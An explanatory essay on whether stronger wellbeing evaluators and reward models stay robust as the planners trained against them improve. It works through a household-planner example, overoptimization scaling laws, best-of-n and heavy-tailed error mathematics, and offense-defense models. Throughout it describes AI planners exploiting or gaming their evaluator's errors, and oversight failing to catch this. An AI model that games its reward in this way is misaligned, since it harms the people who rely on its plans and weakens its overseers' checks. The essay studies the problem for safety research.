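# Whether more capable wellbeing evaluators stay ahead of the optimizers they judge

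## What it means for an evaluator of wellbeing to stay ahead

A wellbeing evaluator is a machine-learning model that reads a description of a situation, a plan or a life and scores how good it is for the people in it. Developers can use these scores to train another AI system, rewarding it when its plans score well, and over many rounds it learns to produce high-scoring plans. Those plans may not be the best for people, because every learned model makes mistakes and the system is rewarded whenever the evaluator scores a plan too highly. It is an open question in AI safety research whether evaluators can improve fast enough to keep judging plans reliably as the systems producing them also improve.

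### A planner and its score

Suppose a company asks thousands of people to read pairs of short accounts of somebody's year and pick the year that was better to live through. It trains a model on their choices to score any such account. Then it builds a planner that advises households on work, moving house, savings and caring for relatives. For each plan, a simulator writes an account of the year that would follow, the scoring model scores it, and training pushes the planner towards plans whose accounts score high.

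The scoring model is the evaluator, and the planner is the optimizer. An optimizer is anything that searches for high scores or trains towards them, from a program that generates a hundred plans and keeps the highest-scoring one to a capable AI agent. The score is the number the evaluator gives. The true value is how good the year would be for the people who live it, and it affects the planner's reward only through the score. We assume the accounts are honest, because a planner that tampers with what the evaluator reads poses a different problem.

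The evaluator in this case already exists. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write pairs of short scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they would be for a typical person in the United States. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers discarded those with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs. They then trained language models to give each scenario s a score U(s). When people prefer scenario a to scenario b, the training penalty is −log σ(U(a) − U(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.05 if U(a) is three points above U(b), and about 3.05 if it is three points below. Only the difference between scores affects the penalty, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and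 colleagues (2022) applied the same method to some 27,000 short videos.

Pleasantness is one account of what makes a life good, but many people would reject it as a complete account. A model could therefore reproduce the workers' rankings perfectly and still give scores that differ from true value.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained in this way, correctly ordered about 80% of ordinary test pairs and 63% of a harder set, where guessing gives 50%. Some of its individual scores were strange. It gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to $101,000 and 11.5 to $101,101, so a planner trained on the scores would get more reward for steering a household to the smaller prize. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. These inputs were all plain sentences with no trickery in them.

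RoBERTa-large is a weak model by 2026 standards, so suppose the company has a far better evaluator. Only one in ten thousand of the planner's candidate plans leads to a bad year that this evaluator scores above every good one. The evaluator is then right on 99.99% of ordinary plans, and a household that took a plan at random would have a 0.01% chance of getting one of these bad plans. But the planner submits the highest-scoring of n candidates, so the chance that it submits a bad one is 1 − 0.9999^n. With the same evaluator, that chance rises from 1% for a hundred candidates to just under 10% for a thousand, 63% for ten thousand, and nearly 100% for a hundred thousand.

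Average accuracy weights each error by how often the input occurs, and the optimizer changes how often it occurs. Researchers therefore use a separate concept, worst-case robustness, for how well an evaluator does on inputs chosen to make it err. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee any minimum level of worst-case robustness. The gap between the two is harder to see because the scenario and video datasets contain only comparisons on which people largely agreed (for the videos, at least eight out of nine annotators). Tests on these datasets measure accuracy on clear-cut cases, but a planner can also choose options that aren't clear-cut.

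### How an optimizer presses on a score

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the planner unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the planner. The planner produces a plan, the evaluator scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the planner's parameters to make plans like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of rounds, an error that once received a high score may appear constantly. When the evaluator in this loop has learned from preference comparisons, as the company's has, researchers call it a reward model. A developer can also use an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted for a verdict without special training, with or without written reasoning first.

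Researchers often measure the strength of optimization by KL divergence, which is how far a trained model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started from. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of producing an output to the old model's, averaged over the new model's outputs. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so a thousand candidates give about 6 units and sixty thousand only about 10. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect.

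Overoptimization, the failure that matters most here, is the stage at which the score still rises while the true value falls. Nobody can observe it directly without knowing the true value, and collecting enough human judgments is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a larger "gold" reward model as a substitute for the true value. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then measured how far the smaller models' scores diverged from the gold model's. The design is cheap and repeatable, but strictly it measures only how far one model departs from another, so it cannot detect mistakes that the two share.

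A second set of terms comes from computer security. An adversarial input is one that someone found by searching for inputs that the model gets wrong. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which such an input produces a wrong verdict. Adversarial training retrains the model on the inputs that fooled it, in the hope that it will also resist others. In games and other settings with many moves, the attack may be an adversarial policy, a whole strategy that researchers train to beat one opponent by inducing its mistakes. Such a policy may play poorly against anyone else.

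This vocabulary fits the planner even though nobody built it to attack anything. Hendrycks (2023) said in the talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions* that a system optimizing a proxy is "functionally adversarial to that proxy". Past a certain point, training for a high score is the same as searching for inputs that the evaluator overrates.

### Where the demand came from

Worry about badly chosen objectives is older than learned evaluators. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of how often current AI agents game their rewards, traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003. Dan Hendrycks, then at UC Berkeley, and his co-authors recast it as a problem of adversarial robustness in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021). They imagined one neural network serving as a learned utility function and a second tasked with maximizing it. The second network, they argued, would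 have an incentive to "find and exploit any errors in the learned utility proxy". They asked researchers to make learned reward functions robust to such exploitation and to test them regularly for loopholes, and they wanted monitoring that could catch gaming when robustness failed.

A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) described almost the same arrangement as the planner and its evaluator, in which one AI encodes a proxy for human values and another adjusts its behavior to score well on it. The paper dropped an assumption common in earlier research on adversarial inputs, that the attacker can change an image only too slightly for a person to notice. A planner has no such limit. It can produce any plan, including one that a person would find bizarre, and often no person will read it. So an evaluator that resists small changes has passed a much easier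 test than the proposal requires.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives the demand a mathematical form. If V(π, R) is the value a planner π achieves by the true standard R and V(π, R′) is its value by the learned standard R′, the developer should choose R′ to minimize the largest gap |V(π, R) − V(π, R′)| over all planners π that might be trained on it. An ordinary accuracy test averages over a fixed set of inputs, whereas this criterion depends only on the planner for which the evaluator is most wrong. Calculating the gap requires R, but nobody can write R down for human lives, which is why the company had to ask people. The formula therefore sets a target without giving a way to check whether an evaluator has met it.

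Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that a fully robust human value function "should be safe to optimize". That follows if "robust" means agreeing with the true value everywhere, but the claim is weaker if it means agreeing with what crowd workers would have answered, since the workers can be wrong about what makes a year good. Neither paper specified how good an evaluator would have to be. Hendrycks, commenting on the 2021 paper in the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that value learning would need to reach an "as-of-yet unclear level of superhuman performance".

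### Three meanings of "ahead"

People who hope that better evaluators will stay ahead of their optimizers can have quite different things in mind.

The evaluator may be ahead of the planner in **general capability**, meaning that it is larger, better informed, and better at reasoning about questions such as what a move to another city does to a marriage. This lead is the easiest to arrange, at least while developers can choose which model does the scoring, but it is also the least certain to help. It would help if robustness increased with capability. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI expected worst-case robustness to keep lagging behind average performance, though it granted that more capable models are often somewhat more robust. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' safety test scores with their general capability and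 found that some tests of adversarial robustness track capability, while others seem to measure something else. The lead can also disappear if the planner is upgraded and the evaluator is not, so some alignment researchers ask instead for designs that still work whichever of the two is more capable, a property they call robustness to relative scale.

An evaluator can be ahead because fooling it takes more resources than the optimizer has. For example, if an evaluator badly overrates one plan in a million, the planner that draws a thousand candidates will submit such a plan in about one run in a thousand, and nearly all of its gains in score will come from better years. Hendrycks and Mazeika make this point when they write that an optimizer can be pushed to pursue an objective correctly if gaming it is hard enough. They borrowed the idea from information security, where defenders facing powerful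 adversaries try to make attacks harder but don't expect to rule them out.

The condition is too strict in one way. Training favours the easier route to a higher score, so it may be enough for an exploit to be harder to reach than an honest improvement of the same size. But a household's year can only get so good, and once honest improvements run out, a planner still being trained to score higher can do so only through exploits. The difficulty of finding an exploit also depends on the planner's access to the evaluator. FAR.AI distinguishes three levels of access: knowing only roughly how the evaluator works, being able to query it freely, and being able to read its parameters. Reinforcement learning puts the planner at least at the second level, because it queries the evaluator at every step. Once the planner has found an exploit, it may be able to reuse it without further search.

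The evaluator's robustness may grow faster than the optimizer's strength. If a planner searches a hundred candidates and the evaluator badly overrates one in ten thousand, there is a 1% chance of a bad plan. If each new evaluator then cuts the error rate tenfold while each new planner searches a hundred times as many candidates, the chance rises to just under 10% after one generation and 63% after two, even though the evaluator is by then a hundred times more accurate. If the two rates were swapped, the chance would fall about tenfold with each generation.

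Researchers call this relation the offense-defense balance. It describes how the effort needed to find errors compares with the effort needed to remove them, and how that ratio changes as both sides put in more. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measures it for text classifiers by plotting the computing power an attacker needs for a 2% attack success rate against the computing power the defender has put into adversarial training. A slope of 1 means that the success rate stays the same when both sides double their computing power. Each doubling favors the attacker if the slope is below 1 and the defender if it is above 1. The slope doesn't show who is ahead today, so an evaluator could gain on its optimizer every year and still lose to it for the next ten.

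Evidence on one of these meanings often reveals little about the others. When a weak adversarial policy beats a superhuman Go program, it shows that general capability does not guarantee robustness, but a single match is not enough to estimate a growth rate. Experiments that record the resources used in each successful attack provide evidence on the second meaning. Only studies that vary the resources of both sides can provide much evidence about growth, and even then researchers have to extrapolate from the models they tested to stronger ones.

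### How much robustness is enough

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report on terminology for the US standards institute NIST, treats risk as depending on both how exposed a system is to an attack and how severe the outcome would be. It recommends no tolerable level of risk, because that depends on the use. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines": a system that succeeds with probability p has −log10(1 − p) nines, so a 99.99% success rate is four nines. The company's first evaluator has four nines on ordinary plans. When a planner draws ten thousand candidates, the evaluator's success rate drops to 37%, or about 0.2 nines, and only this lower figure matters to the household.

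For most uses, some number of nines of reliability is enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, are an exception because even one such failure is intolerable, so every further nine is worth having. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* sets a bar that sounds lower. It counts the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophe. It would accept attackers who permanently trick a system out of 10% more resources in a trade. It would also accept attackers who divert most of a system's resources for a while, provided that the damage is not lasting and the attackers eventually run out of tricks.

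By that standard, the household planner could get by with an evaluator that overrates a fair number of plans. A family that is miserable in a new city will usually notice within months, and it can move back and tell the company. But if a government used the same planner and evaluator to redesign its pension system, one overrated plan could go unnoticed for thirty years, and the people it harmed could not get those years back.

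## Arguments over whether a stronger evaluator can keep pace

People who expect evaluators to keep up with improving planners usually rely on three premises. The first is that judging a plan is easier than making one, so the evaluator needs less ability than the planner. The second is that developers choose which model does the judging, so they can pick one at least as strong as the planner. The third is that people will notice and correct the evaluator's mistakes before they do much damage. These premises are plausible for ordinary plans, but critics doubt that they hold for plans a planner found by searching for high scores.

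### Judging and producing

A sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two. Many other things also seem easier to judge than to make. People who could never design a kitchen know whether they like cooking in one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI agents on learned rewards, assumes that for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior. If that is true, a company can supervise a planner that plans better than any of its staff.

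Sudoku is a favorable case for the evaluator because a correct grid can be checked directly. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on how one AI system might supervise another, contrasts it with steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture or text. Anyone who finds a hidden message can prove it is there by extracting it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains no message. Household plans are more like steganography than sudoku. One clause in a loan agreement may be enough to show that a plan is bad, but to show that the plan is good, the evaluator would have to rule out every such clause, along with every quarrel and illness that the plan makes more likely.

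The premise also assumes that the producer is trying to do good work. A teacher can usually mark an essay more easily than write one. But suppose a student studies ten thousand of that teacher's marked essays and cares only about the mark. This makes the student's task easier, because an overrated essay will do as well as a good one, and the teacher's harder, because the marks now have to be right even for essays that no honest student would write. Some critics' conclusion that judging has no advantage once the producer knows how the judge works seems too strong as a general rule, since the student still has to find an overrated essay, and writing a good one may be less trouble. But everyday experience of marking, reviewing and inspecting is a poor guide to judging under optimization.

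Human judgment has a similar limit. People learned to tell sound arguments from unsound ones by dealing with other people, whose powers of persuasion were limited. Critics infer that this ability holds up when the search for persuasive arguments is roughly as intense as people can make it, and fails somewhere beyond that. They think we can predict this failure without knowing what form it will take. Early web search engines failed in this way when they ranked pages by how often a word appeared, which worked tolerably well for pages written for readers but badly once spammers wrote pages for the ranking. An evaluator that perfectly imitated its human judges would have the same limit as they do, so improving the imitation would not help.

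One answer is that developers don't need to search so hard for highly rated plans. Many copies of a roughly human-level planner could do useful work without any copy putting more pressure on its evaluators than a clever colleague would. The difficulty is building such a planner, because training it to get the highest possible rating may be easier than training it to stop at human level and stay honest.

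Another answer is to divide the judgment into small steps. Mathematicians can check very long proofs line by line because no single line needs to be hard. In debate, a proposed training method, two AI systems argue in front of a judge and each gains by pointing out the other's mistakes. Its supporters hope this would let people judge far more complicated claims than they can today. It is unclear how much of a wellbeing judgment can be divided this way. An evaluator can check separately whether a job comes with a pension, but whether a longer commute is worth it for a daughter who is happier at school depends on the rest of the family's life that year.

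### Keeping the evaluator ahead

If judging has no built-in advantage, developers can try to give the evaluator one. They can build the planner and the evaluator from the same model, so that any improvement to the model reaches both, and then give the evaluator more time to think, run more copies of it or provide it with better information.

Iterated amplification, another training proposal, does this in stages. At the start, a person is more capable than the AI system and trains it directly. Copies of the trained system then help the person judge its successor, and copies of each successor help judge the one after it. The judging team only has to be stronger than the version it is currently training. Researchers who favor this approach want the overseer to be more capable than the system it trains and to see some of that system's reasoning.

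The main objection is that such designs are not robust to relative scale. If the planner improves a lot and the evaluator does not, the planner will find plans that exploit the evaluator's weaknesses. People who raise this objection often expect AI capabilities to rise steeply at some point. If that happens, the planner could pull ahead of the evaluator between tests.

Other researchers are less worried, because developers can measure how strong the planner and the evaluator each are. If training goes in small steps, developers only have to assume that one more update won't make the planner much better. But planning and judging are different skills, and a single network that learns both may improve faster at finding exploits than at spotting them. Measuring an evaluator's strength is also hard, because what matters is its worst-case robustness, and developers can test that only with attacks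 that somebody has already thought of.

The training algorithm, rather than the planner, may be what finds the evaluator's errors. Suppose the evaluator scores any year with gardening in it two points too high. During training the planner happens to recommend an allotment, gets a good score, and comes to recommend allotments more often. An overseer who reads its reasoning finds only talk of vegetables and fresh air, with no sign of a scheme, because the planner has none and the training algorithm simply reinforces whatever scores well. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that many algorithms for finding adversarial inputs are much simpler than the networks they defeat. An evaluator can therefore be far more intelligent than its optimizer and still have its errors exploited by it.

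Defenders reply that training is slow and leaves a record. A developer who has saved a thousand versions of the planner can find where a bad habit began in about ten inspections, by halving the range each time, and then retrain from just before that point. This works if someone recognizes the habit as bad. The training process still keeps its main advantage, that it can make far more attempts than anyone can study.

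### Planners that do not aim at the score

Some critics think it is a mistake to have a planner optimize for an evaluator's rating, and that making both more intelligent together would not fix it, because a smarter planner also better understands how to exploit the evaluator. They doubt that even a human-level evaluator could resist a human-level planner that cared only about its rating. They also argue that a simple goal doesn't make the problem easier, since a planner would still search for inputs that fool an evaluator that only had to count diamonds. If they are right, a subtler theory of wellbeing would not solve the problem.

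One proposal is to give the planner a different motive. Suppose two planners give the same advice today, but one chooses whichever plan the evaluator would rate highest, while the other wants families to have good years and treats the evaluator's scores as evidence about which plans would bring them. If the evaluator overrates any year spent near the sea, the planner that wants high ratings will eventually start sending families to the coast as it becomes more capable. The planner that wants good years might notice the same quirk, but it would have no reason to exploit it, because a higher score would not make the families' years any better. Developers could still use an evaluator to train such a planner, provided that the finished planner does not treat the score as its goal.

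It is far from clear that training would produce the right motive. The two planners earn the same reward where the evaluator is accurate, but the one that aims at the score earns more where the evaluator overrates something. Training therefore favors the planner with the wrong motive once it encounters the seaside error.

The planner with the better motive would also have to learn what a good year is, and what it learned would contain errors. Supporters think it would not look for ways to exploit those errors, because people who care about something don't usually search for ways to fool themselves about it. Doubters answer that new circumstances after training would expose errors it had never learned to avoid. The proposal also doesn't help with best-of-n sampling, because a program that keeps the highest-scoring of a thousand plans selects for high scores by design.

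FAR.AI's agenda compares methods of training and checking AI systems. It gives subjective ratings of how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit the models that help train or check it.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
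| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then amplification using copies | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation looks safer because the system only has to match what people did, but for the same reason its performance levels off at about the human level. An evaluator that only audits the finished planner also faces less optimization pressure. But FAR.AI warns in its agenda that a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive system over one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and try again, and each retry gives the planner another chance to pass by luck or by exploiting the check.

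### Correcting errors as they appear

A critic of the agenda has argued that ordinary training with human feedback doesn't need a robust evaluator. When the planner starts exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, people reviewing a sample of its plans mark them down, the developer retrains the evaluator on their verdicts, and training continues. The evaluator has to be right only about the plans that the current planner produces, and only until the next batch of reviews. On this view, a less robust evaluator just requires more human reviews, and the number needed should fall over time because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples.

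Adam Gleave, who wrote *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, came to accept much of this for reward models that developers keep retraining on fresh human judgments. At worst, he thought, the planner would move from one exploit to another and end up useless, but probably not dangerous. He still thought the retraining could require an enormous number of human reviews. Suppose, for example, that the evaluator's errors depend on twenty yes-or-no features of a plan, such as whether it involves a move or a new loan. About twenty corrections are enough if each one teaches the evaluator about a whole feature, but if each fixes only one exact combination of features, there are 2^20 combinations to go through, or just over a million. In that case the developer might as well drop the evaluator and have people score the plans directly.

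The critic's evidence was that human feedback already worked well and worked better with larger models. Gleave replied that this success might not carry over, because feedback on current models mostly brings out abilities they already have. Training a planner to do what no person can might take far more feedback, and developers try to collect as little as they can because it is expensive.

The two also disagreed about the harm an exploited reward model can do. The critic expected a somewhat worse product, with a fault that would show up early and that companies would have a strong commercial reason to fix. Gleave worried that even a short period of rewarding bad behavior might give the planner a tendency that later corrections would teach it to hide. As a precaution, he suggested that the developer train the planner against the current evaluator, have people review the results, retrain the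 evaluator, and then return the planner to its earlier saved state before training it again. The final planner would never have received a reward for the exploit. This method would use more human feedback, and the extra amount would be a rough measure of the burden created by the lack of robustness.

Continual correction works only if reviewers can recognize the exploits that fool the evaluator. One suggestion is to let reviewers answer "I don't know" when a plan is too complex to judge, and to train the evaluator to do the same, so that such plans get slower scrutiny. Recognizing that a plan is strange may be easier than scoring it correctly, but in 2023 Gleave considered even that problem far from solved.

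Judging wellbeing involves a delay that the exchange left out. A code reviewer can run the code immediately, but a family finds out whether its year was good only at the end of the year, when the company may already have trained several new planners. Reviewers can read the simulated account at once and give their opinion, but the evaluator learned from the same kind of opinion, and theirs may contain the same mistakes.

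### FAR.AI's forecast

FAR.AI thought measurement could settle part of the dispute. Researchers already had scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as developers use more computing power. In its 2023 agenda, FAR.AI called for similar laws for robustness, so that researchers could compare how fast robustness and general capability improve. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them will widen. If both improve at the same rate, the gap may stay the same, and if robustness improves faster, the gap will eventually close.

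Suppose that an evaluator's error is a·F^(−α) on ordinary plans and b·F^(−β) on adversarial inputs, where F is the computing power used in training. The ratio of adversarial to ordinary error is then (b/a)·F^(α−β). If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, ten thousand times as much computing power cuts the ordinary error a hundredfold and the adversarial error tenfold. Both errors fall, but the ratio between them becomes ten times larger.

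*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) applies this kind of comparison to different sorts of text. The study trained 255 language models, with 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations each, and tested them on academic subjects, varieties of English from around the world and questions about AI risk. The gaps between groups of text did not all change in the same way with scale, so a bigger model does not always catch up on the inputs where it does worst. These tests were fixed, so they don't show what happens when an optimizer chooses the inputs. The β in the formula also depends on the attack, so the slope could be much worse against a stronger optimizer than against today's attacks.

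The agenda also estimated a 20% chance that somebody would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It gave a 45% chance of a solution after that point and a 35% chance that there would never be one. All three figures use the agenda's lenient standard, which tolerates non-catastrophic exploits. They were one organization's subjective estimates, published in March 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4.

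The 20% reflected both the chance of a sudden insight and the possibility that systems would become more robust as they became more competent. Many failures of current systems look like incompetence. Even the superhuman Go program that FAR.AI's researchers had beaten was known to struggle with positions that require careful counting. Perhaps a system that understood its subject would not have such gaps. But a decade of research had brought only modest progress, so anyone who expected transformative AI soon had little reason to expect a solution first.

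The case for a later solution was that much more money would go into the problem once a large part of the economy depended on AI systems, and that AI could do some of the research. Attackers would gain from the same advances, but FAR.AI hoped defenders would pull ahead, as they eventually did in cryptography. For decades, codebreakers broke most new ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, is still secure in practice. The 35% reflected the possibility that progress would keep helping attack and defense equally. Human-level intelligence is evidently not enough for robustness, since cults have persuaded intelligent people to give up their savings and sometimes their lives.

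The cryptography precedent shows that a long run of defeats can end, but it may not transfer to wellbeing. Every extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try, while adding almost no work for the user. Nobody knows of a similar setting on an evaluator. A cipher's designers can also state exactly what it is supposed to do, whereas the developers of a wellbeing evaluator can't write down the true value it is supposed to match.

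### Whether the errors run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a more general reason to think that defenders might win in the end. One of their models covers zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. The attacker finds A of a program's N flaws at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. On average, the attacker is left with A × (N − D)/N usable flaws, as long as neither side has found them all.

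Suppose an attacker and a defender make equal efforts to find ten flaws. If each finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten. At first, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both helps the attacker. Later, the defender has fixed nearly all the flaws, and extra effort by both helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, in which an attacker can concentrate on gaps in the defender's line until the defender has enough troops to hold all of it.

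If evaluators follow this pattern, stronger AI making exploitation worse for a while would not show that it always will. But the improvement could come very late, because a planner that can reuse its exploits may need only one. With a thousand errors and equal effort on both sides, the expected number of usable errors peaks at 250 and doesn't drop below one until each side has found 999.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. Attackers must be able to exploit gaps while the defender's coverage is still thin, which is surely true of evaluators today. The overall attack must fail if it fails at every point. The attacker must gain almost nothing at a fully covered point, and the defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment.

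Missile defense probably fails the last of these conditions. If each interceptor stops its target 90% of the time and both sides launch ten missiles, one gets through on average. If both launch a thousand, a hundred get through. Greater numbers keep helping the attacker because interceptors get in each other's way and can't form a solid wall around a ship. An evaluator that catches a fixed share of overrated plans likewise misses more of them as their number grows, even if it checks every plan.

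Retraining may also fail to remove an error. FAR.AI's agenda cites a 2017 experiment in which researchers retrained networks on slightly altered inputs that had fooled them. The networks then resisted the usual attacks in a tiny region around each input, but inputs designed to fool a different network still fooled them.

An evaluator's errors are finite, but a vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10^2000 possible plans of five hundred words, so nobody will correct the errors one at a time. In practice they can run out only if they fall into a manageable number of groups, each with a common cause that retraining can remove. The seaside error might have such a cause, and a few dozen corrected examples could be enough to teach the evaluator that living by the sea doesn't guarantee a good year. An error that appears only when a particular kind of job, illness and family history occur together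 may not share its cause with any others, and correcting it would fix little else.

The zero-day model also assumes that no new flaws appear while the two sides search. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win in the long run if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Retraining changes an evaluator's parameters, so it can create errors as well as remove them. Changes in the world can also make an unchanged evaluator wrong. An evaluator that learned before 2020 what working from home was like would have needed correcting a year later.

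One of their results gives some support for building the planner and the evaluator from the same model. Defenders do better when they and attackers tend to find the same flaws. A company could therefore run a copy of the planner against the evaluator before the real training begins and correct the flaws it exploits, hoping that the real planner would have found mostly the same ones. The company would still have to recognize the exploits. If its reviewers share the evaluator's mistaken idea of a good year, they will approve the overrated plans that the trial run turns up.

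## Mathematical results on choosing what an imperfect evaluator scores highest

An evaluator's errors do harm only when the optimizer chooses options the evaluator has misjudged. How often that happens depends on how many errors there are and how they are distributed, and we can calculate it in simple models.

### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose the household planner draws n candidate plans and submits the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true value V plus an error E. V and E are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and s respectively. When s is 1, the evaluator's typical error is as large as the typical difference in value between a plan and the average plan.

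The scores then have variance 1 + s², so the highest of n scores is m√(1 + s²) on average, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. True value accounts for 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in scores, and because the variables are normal, it also makes up that share of any given score in expectation. The submitted plan therefore has an expected true value of m/√(1 + s²) and an expected error of s²m/√(1 + s²).

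For a thousand candidates m is about 3.24, and for a million it is about 4.86. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula m ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which matches both figures to within 0.01.

| Candidates | s | Expected score | Expected true value | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
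| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

True value rises with more candidates for both evaluators, so overoptimization never sets in. With a thousand candidates, halving s adds 0.61 to the true value, and the noisier evaluator would need almost thirty times as many candidates to match that. The household's shortfall from what a perfect evaluator would give it also grows with more candidates. With s = 1, it is 0.95 for a thousand candidates and 1.42 for a million.

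The optimizer's curse is the gap between the chosen option's score and its true value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favors options with positive errors. If three options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option is overestimated by 0.85 on average. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler recalculated the results for true values that are further apart. At a spacing of 1, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At a spacing of 3, the average overestimate falls to 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. The overestimate is largest when the options hardly differ, which is also when choosing the wrong one matters least.

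The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the estimate is too optimistic but the decision may still be fine. In the normal model, the highest-scoring plan is the best bet.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards its prior expectation, which here means dividing the score by 1 + s². This can change the ranking only if s varies between plans. For example, a plan that scores 4 with s = 1 has an expected value of 2, while one that scores 3 with s = 0.5 has an expected value of 2.4. An evaluator could use this correction to mark down unfamiliar plans, but only if it had a measure of how unreliable it was on them. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explainer of the method, raised a similar doubt about where the prior expectations should come from.

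### Errors with heavy tails

In a normal distribution, an error more than five standard deviations too high occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often, because its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed error can undo the benefits of search. One of their theorems assumes that the error is heavy-tailed and independent of value, and that value has a sufficiently thinner tail. As the score a plan must reach rises, the expected true value of the plans that reach it then falls back to the average for all plans. "Catastrophic" here means that the household gains nothing from the search.

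An evaluator could score 999 plans in a thousand exactly right and add an error to the rest, regardless of their value. The error is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². On an ordinary test, this evaluator would look far better than either evaluator in the table. With a thousand candidates, the submitted plan has an expected true value of about 2.9, as good as the table's better evaluator achieves. With a million candidates, about a thousand plans carry errors, and the largest error is typically around 40. No plan has a true value near that, so the planner almost always submits a plan because of its error. The submitted plan's expected score is about 56, and its expected true value is below 0.1.

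Making these errors ten times rarer would not protect the household. About a hundred of the million plans would still be bad. The largest error among them would be around 12, and the plan with that error would still outscore one with a true value of 5. If a fraction c of plans carry errors, the largest error among n candidates grows in proportion to √(nc), while the best true value grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n). A planner that searches a thousand times as many candidates therefore needs an evaluator whose errors are hundreds of times rarer.

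Developers often penalize KL divergence during reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its starting point, where they trust the evaluator. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty doesn't rule out the problem either. In the example above, a planner could raise its expected score by at least 10 by moving 1% of its output to plans with errors over 1,000, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. It could gain at least as much by producing a plan with an error over a million once in 100,000 plans, at a divergence of only about 0.0002. For any penalty, some planner has an enormous expected score and almost no divergence, but its plans are no better than before.

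A simple defense is to bound the score, for instance by having the evaluator rate years from 0 to 100. A bounded score can't have a heavy tail, although an overrated plan can still score 100. Kwa and colleagues also warn that a bound distorts goals whose true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to account for very large losses.

One study looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal for 16,000 texts from a language model, but harder to classify for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Thin-tailed scores are evidence of thin-tailed errors but not proof, and samples of this size provide little information about errors rarer than one in ten thousand.

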